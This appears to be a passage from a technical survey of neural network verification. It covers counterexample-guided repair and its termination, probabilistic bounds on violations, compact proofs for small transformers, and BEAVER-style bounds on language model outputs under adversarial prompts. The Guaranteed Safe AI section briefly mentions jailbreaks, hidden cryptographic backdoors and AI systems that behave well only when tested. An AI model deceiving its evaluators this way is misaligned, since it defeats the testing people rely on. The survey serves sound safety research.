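Properties of the form "for every run there exists another" don't reduce to copies either. For example, a lender might require that every rejected applicant could gain approval by raising their income by at most 0.2. Suppose the score is ReLU(x − 0.5) for incomes x between 0 and 1, and the lender approves scores of at least 0.3. Approval then requires an income of at least 0.8. An applicant with an income of 0.5 can reach only 0.7, so the network violates the requirement. To confirm this counterexample, a verifier has to show that the score stays below 0.3 for every income from 0.5 to 0.7. That range contains infinitely many runs, so checking the counterexample is itself a verification query.

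Over-approximation also stops being sound. The triangle relaxation allows scores up to x/2 here, so an income of 0.7 can score 0.35, which would mean approval. In the relaxed model, everyone with an income of at least 0.4 can gain approval, but in the real network nobody below 0.6 can. The extra behaviour in an over-approximation can include a run that the property requires but the network lacks, so a proof about the model no longer carries over to the network.

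Such a requirement, like Bollig's requirement that a network can produce every possible output, still has a finite encoding for a fixed ReLU network, so an algorithm can decide it. However, it cannot be reduced to an ordinary query, so the usual refinement loop does not work.

Choosing a rule for finding the second run is one way to recover an ordinary query. If the rule is "raise income by 0.2", the query is to find an income x in a given range where the network rejects both x and x + 0.2. No such x exists between 0.6 and 0.8, which proves the requirement for that range. As with the docking certificates, somebody has to find a rule that works. A counterexample to one rule doesn't show that the network violates the original requirement, because the applicant might gain approval through a different change.

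## Repairing a network: one constraint for every input

If a verifier finds a real violation, the developer may want to repair the network by finding new weights that satisfy the constraint while the network still does its job well. The lender's requirement that every rejected applicant can gain approval had the form "for every input there exists another". Repair reverses this order, because there must exist weights such that every input gives an allowed output.

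Suppose y = wx + b must not exceed 1 for any x between 0 and 1. If w and b have fixed values, a verifier can check this with one query. If they are unknown, x = 0 requires b ≤ 1, x = 0.5 requires 0.5w + b ≤ 1, and every other input adds its own constraint, so w and b must satisfy infinitely many constraints.

### The full problem and the finite one

In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) write θ for all the network's weights and biases. A function s(y) is non-negative exactly when the output y is allowed. In the example above, s(y) = 1 − y. A cost J(θ) measures how well the network still performs its original task, for instance by its training loss or by how far the weights have moved from their original values.

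| | Full problem | Finite problem after N counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | J(θ) | J(θ) |
| Subject to | s(net_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in the region | s(net_θ(xᵢ)) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N |
| Type of problem | robust optimisation | scenario optimisation |

Robust optimisation looks for the best choice that works for every value of some uncertain quantity, here the input. Scenario optimisation considers only finitely many of those values. The full problem is also a semi-infinite program, which has finitely many unknowns and infinitely many constraints.

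Counterexample-guided repair solves a series of finite problems.

1. Find the weights with the lowest cost that satisfy the constraints collected so far.
2. Run a verifier on the resulting network. If it finds no violation, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the constraint for the input it found and go back to step 1.

CEGIS uses the same kind of loop to find certificates. Unlike in CEGAR, no counterexample is spurious, because the verifier checks the candidate network itself. CEGIS instead approximates the set of acceptable weights. All weights that satisfy the full problem also satisfy the finite problem, but usually other weights do too.

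When the loop stops, its answer is optimal, provided step 1 found a global minimum. Adding constraints can never lower the minimum objective value, so no solution of the full problem has a lower value than the best solution of the finite problem. Once the verifier shows that this best solution satisfies every constraint, it is also optimal for the full problem. If step 1 finds only a local minimum, the result is a local minimum of the full problem too.

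### Which counterexample the verifier returns

Whether the loop stops can depend on which counterexample the verifier returns. Suppose we want the smallest nonnegative number θ that is at least d for every d from 0 to 1, which is 1. The loop starts with no constraints, so its first θ is 0.

A verifier that returns the most-violating counterexample gives d = 1. The next candidate is θ = 1, which satisfies every constraint, so the loop stops after one correction.

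Another verifier might return the midpoint between θ and 1. The candidates are then 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. After k corrections θ is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is still too small, so the loop never stops. If we accept any θ that misses each constraint by at most 0.01, the loop stops after seven corrections, at θ = 127/128.

The midpoint candidates approach the right answer, 1. Boetius and colleagues describe a worse sequence for the same problem, in which the verifier returns 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N, giving 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. Each value is a valid counterexample to the candidate before it, but the candidates approach 1/2. A tolerance of 0.01 doesn't help, because every candidate violates the constraint for d = 1 by more than 1/2.

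Harwood, Papageorgiou and Trespalacios (2019), in *A note on semi-infinite program bounding methods*, found the same error in a published method that was claimed to work with any violated constraint. In their counterexample, the task is to maximise x between −1 and 1 subject to 2x ≤ y for every y between −1 and 1. The right answer is −1/2, but adding violated constraints one at a time can produce the candidates 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which approach 0.

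They also prove a corrected version for continuous functions on closed, bounded sets. The candidates' objective values converge to the optimal value if each counterexample violates its constraint by at least a fixed fraction of the worst violation. The midpoint verifier always returns a counterexample with half the worst violation, so its candidates approach 1. In the sequence that approaches 1/2, the fraction shrinks to zero.

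### When the loop must end

Boetius and colleagues' results depend on the model, the input region and the verifier.

| Model | Input region | Counterexample returned | Must the loop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression and other linear models | closed, bounded, with flat sides | most-violating | yes |
| Single ReLU neuron or linear classifier | box | most-violating, at a corner | yes |
| Neural network | bounded | most-violating | left open |
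| Neural network | unbounded | most-violating | no |
| Any model, even linear regression | bounded | any | no |

The two positive results also assume that the constraint on the output is linear. For y = wx + b, the worst input is then always x = 0 or x = 1, the ends of the range. More generally, the worst value of a linear function on a region with flat sides occurs at a corner. There are finitely many corners, so the verifier eventually returns one that it has returned before. The current weights already satisfy the constraint for that corner, so if it is the worst input, no input violates the constraint.

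A single ReLU or sigmoid neuron is not linear, but increasing any one input can move the output in only one direction. So one of the corners is always among the worst inputs, as with the softmax bound.

This argument fails with two neurons. The sum ReLU(x − θ) + ReLU(θ − x) is the distance between x and θ. It is lowest at x = θ, which can be anywhere in the region and moves whenever θ changes.

### A repair that runs away

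For unbounded regions, Boetius and colleagues' counterexample uses a network with two outputs, ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x), which must add up to at least 1 for every real number x. The repair minimizes J = ReLU(−θ), which equals |θ| when θ is negative and 0 otherwise.

1. The loop can start at θ = 0. Both outputs are then 0 for every x ≥ 0, so all these inputs are equally bad. Suppose the verifier returns x = 0.
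2. The constraint for x = 0 holds if θ ≥ 1, which costs nothing, or if θ ≤ −1, which costs at least 1. The cheapest repair is therefore θ ≥ 1, and the loop can choose θ = 1.
3. Now both outputs are 0 for every x ≥ 1. The verifier returns x = 1, the loop chooses θ = 2, and so on.

The candidates grow forever and the worst violation never shrinks. Yet θ = −1 satisfies the constraint for every x, with an objective value of 1. Every finite list of inputs has a repair with an objective value of 0, but no such repair works for all inputs. If x were at most 10, θ = 11 would work for every input and the loop would end.

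Boetius and colleagues extend this to an unusual network with two parameters, on which the loop ends in some runs but not others. They also give a version with a standard architecture, but the repair can change only one parameter. Neither version covers a standard network in which every weight can change.

### Bounded input regions

Most practical constraints, including those on the ACAS Xu networks, have bounded input regions. A small example shows that the loop can run forever here too, even if the verifier always returns the most-violating counterexample. Take the network

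y = ReLU(x − θ) + ReLU(θ − x) + θ − 1

with x between 0 and 1. The output must not be negative, and θ should be as close to 0 as possible. For any θ between 0 and 1, the worst input is x = θ, where the output is θ − 1.

At θ = 0 the verifier returns x = 0. The constraint for that input requires 2θ − 1 ≥ 0, so the next candidate is θ = 1/2. The verifier then returns x = 1/2, which requires 2θ − 3/2 ≥ 0, so the next candidate is θ = 3/4, followed by θ = 7/8. These are the same candidates that the midpoint verifier produced, and they never reach the right answer, θ = 1.

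In this network a single number sets three biases, whereas repair can usually change every weight and bias separately. But the same sequence can occur when all seven weights and biases can change separately. Let θ be the second neuron's bias, and let J be |θ| plus ten times the total deviation of the other six values from the pattern above. Raising θ is then always the correction that increases J least. Termination therefore can't be guaranteed for every J, though it might still hold for the functions that developers normally minimize, such as the training loss.

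Later work does not seem to have proved termination for those costs. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) still describes the loop as having no general guarantee of termination. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) proves termination for a related method, but it assumes a finite partition of the controller's policy, a finite number of time steps, and a repair step that finds a repair whenever the collected constraints allow one.

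### Accepting a small violation

If small violations are allowed, the loop is guaranteed to end under much weaker conditions. In *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, Mutapcic and Boyd (2009) stop the loop once no constraint is violated by more than a chosen amount V. Their proof that the loop ends assumes that the verifier finds the worst violation, that all candidates lie within a ball of radius R, and that moving a candidate by a distance r changes the value of each constraint by at most Gr, for some fixed G.

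1. If a candidate violates some constraint by more than V, the loop adds that constraint.
2. Every later candidate satisfies it, so the constraint's value differs by more than V between the earlier candidate and any later one.
3. Any two of these candidates are therefore more than V/G apart.
4. Only a finite number of points that far apart fit in the ball. With n unknowns, there are at most (2RG/V + 1)ⁿ.

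The published bound lacks the factor of 2, because the proof uses the diameter of a small ball as if it were the radius.

Mutapcic and Boyd study convex problems, which are easier to optimise, but the proof doesn't need convexity. The proof also applies to ReLU networks with bounded inputs if the weights have fixed limits and step 1 of the loop can solve each finite problem. A limit on θ would also stop the runaway example. If θ could not exceed 100, a counterexample above 99 would leave only θ ≤ −1, and the loop would choose −1.

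The bound is far too large to be useful for a network, since n is about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. In practice, though, loops of this kind often need few rounds. Mutapcic and Boyd designed an array of 40 antennas whose positions were uncertain, and met a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ in 20 rounds. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) also reports that such methods often come close to the optimum in very few rounds.

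A tolerance leaves a small violation in the final network. A margin avoids this by requiring s ≥ c at each counterexample, for some small c > 0, while the verifier still checks s ≥ 0. The same distance argument then works for any counterexample, because s is negative there for the current candidate and at least c for every later one. So the loop must end if the weights are bounded, even if the verifier returns the first violation it finds.

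In the midpoint example, a margin of 0.01 ends the loop after six corrections, at θ ≈ 1.004. This value satisfies every constraint but is slightly larger than necessary. If the only valid repairs satisfy the constraint with equality, a margin rules them all out and the loop ends without an answer.

### Experiments on aircraft and digit networks

Boetius and colleagues compared the two kinds of verifier in practice. They modified ERAN, an existing verifier, so that it could either stop at the first counterexample or continue until it had found the worst one. Both versions used the same method to remove counterexamples.

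For ACAS Xu, they repaired 34 networks that violated the second property, which concerns distant, slow intruders. For MNIST, they repaired a digit classifier 50 times, each time making it robust around a different group of 25 training images. Each pixel could change by up to 0.03, and every repair had a three-hour limit.

| | ACAS Xu | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Successful repairs, worst counterexample | 82.5% | 96% |
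| Successful repairs, first counterexample | 100% | 100% |
| Median accuracy after repair, worst counterexample | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Median accuracy after repair, first counterexample | 99.6% | 97.5% |

For ACAS Xu, accuracy here means agreement with the original network's advice. For MNIST, it means correct answers on test images.

Stopping at the first counterexample made repair faster in most cases on both sets of networks. Repairs took fewer rounds more often with the worst counterexample than with the first, but finding the worst one took so long that the whole repair was usually slower. When repairs with the worst counterexample failed, they had run out of time, and Boetius and colleagues saw no repair that took an unusually high number of rounds.

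These results don't contradict the theory, which shows only that the loop can run forever if the verifier returns arbitrary counterexamples. The experiments also used a margin of 10⁻⁴ at each counterexample, which the non-termination proof does not include. With bounded weights, that margin guarantees that the loop terminates, although it does not explain why the loop needed so few rounds.

A faster search for counterexamples can speed up repair further. Boetius and colleagues also tried searching with an adversarial attack called BIM, using the verifier only when BIM found nothing more. This was the fastest method in 70% of the MNIST repairs, while the verifier that stops at the first counterexample was fastest on its own in 26%. On ACAS Xu, however, BIM generally found no counterexamples, even though they existed.

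### Replacing infinitely many constraints

For linear models, the loop is unnecessary because the constraints at the corners of the input range imply all the others. In the example y = wx + b ≤ 1, the corner constraints are b ≤ 1 and w + b ≤ 1, so a solver can handle the full problem directly.

Boetius and colleagues tested this on 100 linear models that predict where a number belongs in a sorted list of 190,000 integers. When predictions had to be within 100 places of the correct position, the direct method succeeded for 72% of the models. Two repair loops, SpecRepair and Ouroboros, succeeded for 58% and 30%. With a limit of 150 places, the rates were 97%, 94% and 77%. SpecRepair could run for only two rounds and Ouroboros for only five, which may explain part of the difference. The direct method finds a repair whenever one exists with a margin of 0.01, so the other 28% of models had no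 such repair at the 100-place limit.

For nonlinear models, a grid of inputs can replace the loop. If s changes by at most L per unit of distance and every input lies within h of a grid point, then requiring s ≥ Lh at the grid points guarantees s ≥ 0 everywhere. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses a grid with margins of this kind to repair safety certificates in a single step, changing only the last layer. Like input splitting, this suits networks with few input dimensions. At ten points per dimension, the grid has 100,000 points for an ACAS Xu network and 10⁷⁸⁴ for a network that takes MNIST images.

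Another option is to compute bounds that cover many inputs at once. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) computes such bounds for all inputs similar to each member of a chosen set, and changes the network so that similar inputs get consistent outputs. By contrast, *WARP* (2026), which repairs transformers that classify text, guarantees its corrections only for a finite list of inputs.

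Rounding also leaves finitely many possible networks, and each counterexample rules out at least the current one. If step 1 can solve each finite problem exactly, the loop must end whichever counterexamples the verifier returns. But 13,000 weights of 32 bits each allow 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ combinations, so the loop could still take too long to be practical.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) classifies the difficulty of deciding whether changing at most k weights can repair a network. If the new weights must come from a finite grid, the problem is in Σ₂ᴾ, a class that contains NP and covers questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" If the weights can be any real numbers, the problem can be written as a formula over the real numbers that begins "there exist weights such that for all inputs" and uses only sums, products and comparisons. The paper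 conjectures that both problems are among the hardest of their kind.

Tarski's method can decide any statement of the second type, so it can determine whether a ReLU network has a repair even when the counterexample loop would run forever. However, the method would take far too long for networks of practical size.

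## Small transformers and language models: bounding how often a constraint fails

The repair methods in the previous section aim to remove every violation. Developers may instead accept a network that fails rarely, say on at most one input in a million. A single bad input cannot refute such a constraint, so a verifier has to keep a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a violation and refine them until both are on the same side of the limit.

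### Two bounds instead of a counterexample

Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), its inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the constraint forbids outputs above 1. Exactly half of the inputs violate the constraint. A verifier can approach this fraction by dividing the square of possible inputs into boxes and bounding the output on each box.

On a 2 × 2 grid, the top right box contains only violations and the bottom left box contains none, ignoring single points at the corners, which have probability zero. The other two boxes are undecided, so the probability of a violation is between 0.25 and 0.75. On an n × n grid, the n boxes along the diagonal are undecided, and the bounds are 0.5 − 1/(2n) and 0.5 + 1/(2n). An 8 × 8 grid gives an upper bound of 0.5625, which proves that the network fails on at most 60% of inputs. The network in fact fails on at most 50% of inputs,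 but no grid can prove this. Narrowing the gap between the bounds to one in a million leaves about a million undecided boxes.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) turns this idea into an algorithm that splits only where necessary.

1. Take the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
2. Bound the network's output on each one, using the same kind of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN.
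3. If every input in a box violates the constraint, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If none does, subtract it from the upper bound.
4. Split the remaining boxes and repeat.

The algorithm splits inputs instead of ReLUs because the probability of a box is easy to compute. The regions in which particular ReLUs are active usually have slanted sides, which makes their probability harder to compute. *BaB-prob* (2025) nevertheless splits on the inputs of hidden neurons. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) splits the input space, guided by the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs.

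All of this requires a known input distribution. Boetius and colleagues' algorithm also requires a formula for the probability that an input falls in any given box. Such formulas exist for independent variables, mixtures of simple distributions and Bayesian networks, which describe how variables depend on each other. The algorithm can also handle correlated normal variables, because an extra linear layer can produce them from independent ones. Nobody has such a formula for realistic photographs. The result also holds only for the chosen distribution. If the inputs in the example were always above 0.5 in practice, every one would violate the constraint.

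The two bounds converge on the true probability, so the algorithm ends unless that probability is exactly at the limit, like the 50% above. The proof also assumes that outputs exactly on the edge of the forbidden set have probability zero. The problem is at least as hard as any in #P, the class of problems of counting solutions. Counting solutions is at least as hard as telling whether one exists, since a count above zero means one does.

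This approach can handle the requirement that two groups have similar approval rates, which the product networks for fairness could not express. A common version requires the disadvantaged group's rate to be at least 80% of the other group's. If the verifier has shown that the first rate is between 0.45 and 0.47 and the second between 0.50 and 0.52, the ratio is at least 0.45/0.52, or about 87%, so the verifier doesn't need to split any further.

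On a set of fairness problems from earlier work, the algorithm solved four more than the older tool FairSquare within 15 minutes. On the problems both solved, its median time was 4 seconds and FairSquare's was 44. The networks in these problems had only one or two hidden neurons. In a robustness study on ACAS Xu, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes reported for another tool. Boetius and colleagues also built a harder benchmark that predicts income from up to eight inputs, and solved seven of its eight problems within an hour each.

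### Proving the accuracy of a small transformer

A transformer that reads a short list of tokens has finitely many inputs, so a verifier can measure its exact error rate by running it on all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for shorter proofs based on an explanation of how the model works. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention layer and no ReLU layers, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models answer 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs correctly.

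The model's answer comes from the last position, which attends to all four numbers, and their order hardly affects it. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of the attention by about 3.4, so most of the attention goes to the largest number, and the model copies what it attends to.

One proof strategy uses this structure to check only lists with at most three different numbers. Take the list (5, 9, 20, 7), whose correct answer is 20. Ignoring the small effects of position, the model prefers some wrong answer only if the following sum over the four positions is positive:

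Σᵢ e^(sᵢ)(dᵢ + c)

Here sᵢ is the attention score of the number in position i, dᵢ is how much copying that number favours the wrong answer over 20, and c is the direct effect of the last number, 7. Each position adds its own term to the sum, so replacing both 5 and 9 with whichever has the larger term cannot lower it. So if the model is right on (5, 5, 20, 7) and on (9, 9, 20, 7), it must also be right on (5, 9, 20, 7). The proof assumes the worst possible order to cover the effects of position.

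The number of cases now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, even for longer lists, while the number of possible inputs multiplies by 64 with each number added to the list. The proof counts a list as wrong whenever one of its simplified versions might be wrong, so it can overstate the error rate but not understate it.

Shorter proofs treat even more of the calculation separately and assume the worst case for each part. The table gives a proof's length as the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out.

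| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic, as described above | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less work than running the model on every input. But it only guarantees an error rate of at most 4.7%, almost 60 times the actual rate of 0.08%.

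The averaging step in the last two rows can recover accuracy lost by treating the parts separately. Suppose we want the lowest value of (x − y) + (y + z), where x and z are between 0 and 1 and y is between 0 and 10. The y cancels, so the answer is 0. Minimising the two brackets separately gives −10 + 0 = −10, because it uses y = 10 in the first and y = 0 in the second. The averaging step averages the second bracket over z, which gives y + 0.5, then adds the result to the first bracket and subtracts it from the second. The brackets become x + 0.5 and z − 0.5, whose minimums add up to 0.

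CEGAR refines its approximation in an automatic loop, but here a person who wants a tighter bound has to choose a longer proof or understand more of the model. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, and their bounds were tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely, even among proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations that researchers found by other methods.

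### Noise that nobody can explain

The main obstacle is the part of the model that the explanation leaves out. A large table gives the attention score for every pair of tokens. It has one dominant pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, which gives higher scores to larger numbers. Replacing the table with this pattern causes little error.

The table is a product of several smaller ones, and a shorter proof would simplify each of them before multiplying. Each simplification is also accurate, but the proof then has to assume that the small errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes it useless for proving accuracy. In practice the errors mostly cancel, but Gross and colleagues know of no way to show this without multiplying out the tables, and they suspect that often no shorter argument exists. For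 a different part of the model, using a standard bound on the leftover error reduced the proved accuracy from 63% to 0.0003%.

Later papers apply the method to other small models. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proves bounds close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the analysis to a ReLU layer, which the number-comparing models lack. People still had to write the proofs for each task by hand.

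*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them automatically. A crosscoder is a separate network that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. If εₗ is the largest possible reconstruction error at layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + τₗ

where Kₗ is the most that layer l can magnify a difference and τₗ is the new error at that layer. These errors compound too. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.1, the bound after ten layers is 102.3. The paper reports that current crosscoders give no useful bound for a whole model, though they do for a single ReLU layer.

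Part of τₗ comes from several features affecting the same neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about transformers that hold for every input near a given one, for example that the same tokens continue to receive the most attention. These statements are closer to the robustness queries in earlier sections than to a bound on an error rate.

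### Bounding what a language model writes

For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A violation therefore has a probability even when the prompt is fixed. If the program always picks the most likely token, a single run shows whether the response to that prompt violates the constraint.

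The possible responses form a tree. Suppose the first token is A, B or C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and every response that starts with B violates the constraint. Nothing is known about the others, so the probability of a violation is between 0.2 and 1. The verifier expands A, because it holds the most undecided probability, and finds that 0.63 of the 0.7 leads to compliant responses and 0.07 to violations. The lower bound rises to 0.2 + 0.07 = 0.27. Only C is still undecided, so the upper bound is 0.27 + 0.1 = 0.37. This is enough to prove that the model stays within a limit of 40%, but checking a limit of 30% would require expanding C.

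The verifier can count B as a violation after one token only if nothing later in the response can undo the violation. This holds for a ban on certain words, which is a safety property, but not for a requirement to end with a warning.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of search to models with up to 70 billion parameters. The tool always expands the most probable undecided text, which takes one run of the model. By default it judges only complete responses, so it works with any fixed program that labels a response as compliant or not. It can also check partial text, but only to run faster. In one small example, a model writes shell commands and the constraint bans three strings. After eight runs, the tool bounds the probability of a violation between 0.09 and 0.42. Checking partial text raises the lower bound to 0.17 and saves three of the runs.

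BEAVER can handle such large models because it runs the real model on one prompt and approximates only the unexplored part of the tree, where it assumes any response may or may not satisfy the constraint. A larger model needs more compute for each run but doesn't loosen the bounds, whereas it would for a verifier that has to cover a whole region of inputs.

The search stops when every undecided text has a probability of at most ε, which the user chooses. It always stops if ε is above zero. The probabilities of all texts of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can exceed ε. With ε = 0.001 and responses of up to 32 tokens, the search expands fewer than 32,000 texts. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of expansion reaches the stopping point in fewer runs. But ε limits the probability of each undecided text, not their total probability, so the final gap can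 still be wide. In the shell example, ε is 0.08 and the gap is 0.33. Setting ε to zero would give the exact probability for responses of limited length, but the number of texts to expand grows exponentially with that length.

### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on three tasks: leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, most of which paired a request with adversarial instructions designed to provoke violations. They called a prompt risky if the probability of a violation was above 10% and safe otherwise. The table gives the results for toxicity, with the average bounds on the probability of a violation in the last two columns.

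| Model | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Bounds, BEAVER | Bounds, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 9–32% | 0.3–35% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 68–97% | 5–98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 61–100% | 2–100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 21–43% | 0.4–45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 76–98% | 3–99% |

The sampling method in the last column draws complete responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Its bounds are also certain, but drawing the same response again doesn't tighten them. On this task, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling did, with fewer than a quarter of the runs, and took about two minutes per prompt.

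These bounds can show that a model often fails, but they are far too wide to show that it almost never does. To prove a failure rate below one in a million, the search would have to resolve at least 99.9999% of the probability. In these experiments, BEAVER also set aside the least likely tokens at each step, up to 1% of the probability, and counted them as undecided.

A result for one prompt doesn't cover a reworded version of it, a longer response or a different sampling temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common). The result also depends on the program that labels the responses. For toxicity, that program is another neural network, so its mistakes become part of the constraint.

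An exhaustive search also cannot cover all the long chains of reasoning a model could produce before it answers. Wadhwa and colleagues instead sampled chains and bounded only the probability that the answer following each one would violate the constraint. Two reasoning models often drafted code in the chain that met the security rules. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of violating the rules.

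### What sampling can guarantee

Sampling gives a weaker kind of guarantee, but one that is easy to obtain. If n independent responses contain no violations, the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence intervals, gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation:

1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

The confidence level is 1 − α, so α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. A thousand clean responses give an upper bound of 0.37% on the failure rate. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3.7 million clean responses. The computation for each response grows only in proportion to its length, and the method doesn't need the model's probabilities. This makes it much more practical than searching the tree when the limit is very low and the responses are long. However, the bound can be wrong if the sample is unrepresentative by chance.

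It also cannot show that a violation is possible until one appears in the sample. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the tree for violations directly. They find a direction in the model's internal activations that tends to accompany harmful responses, and expand the texts whose activations align with it. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer violations, but the lower bound is still valid because it sums only the probabilities of real violations.

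They tested this on prompts that request dangerous or illegal help. In one case, sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful response and gave an interval from 0 to 4.9% for the probability of one. With the same budget, the search proved that this probability is at least 0.0000006. That refutes the claim that the model never produces a harmful response to the prompt, but not the claim that it does so at most once in a million attempts. For another prompt, the lower bound was 0.0000013, which refutes both claims. In most experiments, a response counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so a refusal that mentioned one would also count. The method gives no upper bound, so it cannot show that a model is safe.

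Wadhwa and colleagues combined sampling with searching to bound the share of risky prompts in a larger set. They drew their 300 prompts at random from that set, verified each one and applied the Clopper–Pearson method to the number of risky prompts. For toxicity, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 14% of the set is risky for Qwen3-4B, and at least 83% for each of the three worst models. For leaked email addresses, at least 42% of the set is risky for every model. These bounds don't cover attacks outside the set.

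Other researchers give up the guarantee and estimate the probability that a constraint fails. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares several ways to do this for randomly chosen inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where plain sampling would need too many samples. It breaks a rare event into stages, each fairly likely once the previous one has happened. For example, a one-in-a-million event might become six stages, each with a one-in-ten probability that a modest sample is enough to estimate. Such rates matter for widely used models because, at ten million responses a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about ten times daily.

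## Guaranteed safe AI: requirements without an agreed formal statement

The toxicity bounds in the previous section depended on a program that labelled each response as toxic or not. For a requirement such as "do not cause serious harm", nobody has a program or formula that everyone accepts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a three-part proposal for giving advanced AI systems guarantees even about broad requirements like this one.

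- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The world model is necessary because harm happens outside the network. A query about an ACAS Xu network constrains the network's advice, whereas a requirement not to injure anyone concerns what the aircraft do next.

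The world model can over-approximate the world by giving a range of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction. Suppose an AI system controls a heater in a room at 20°C, and the model assumes only that the room warms by 1 to 3 degrees per hour at full power. After eight hours the temperature is between 28 and 44 degrees, which proves that it stays below a limit of 50. After 11 hours it could reach 53 in the model, so the proof fails. If the real room warms by 2 degrees per hour, it reaches only 42 and this counterexample is spurious, but someone may have to run the heater to find out. A physical test like this can cause the harm that the proof was meant to rule out, whereas testing a counterexample on a neural network takes one harmless run.

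The verifier doesn't need to analyse the AI system's weights. In the version that co-author Steve Omohundro favours, the system must supply a proof with each proposed action, and a simple program called a gatekeeper lets the action through only if the proof is valid. This avoids the main limit on the methods in earlier sections. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, largely agrees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, but replies that the guarantees don't concern the weights of large models.

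### The case for guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues begin with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. An attacker can hide a fault that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. A deceptive system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Powerful AI may also change the conditions it operates in, making earlier tests unrepresentative.

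They want AI developers to meet the standards that apply to aircraft and nuclear power plants, and they point to the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI make their strongest argument in response to the objection that the world is too complex to model. Every safety strategy, including testing, relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit so that regulators and the public can challenge them. If nobody can model the world well enough to show that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure that it does by other means either. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can find assumptions that are both true and strong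 enough for a useful proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong, which is more than a plan has to anticipate along its own path.

### What existed by 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the proposal since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed before Ammann. One strand was meant to develop specialised AI systems for the task. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency stopped it because general AI models were likely to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for it went to tools for writing and checking formal models.

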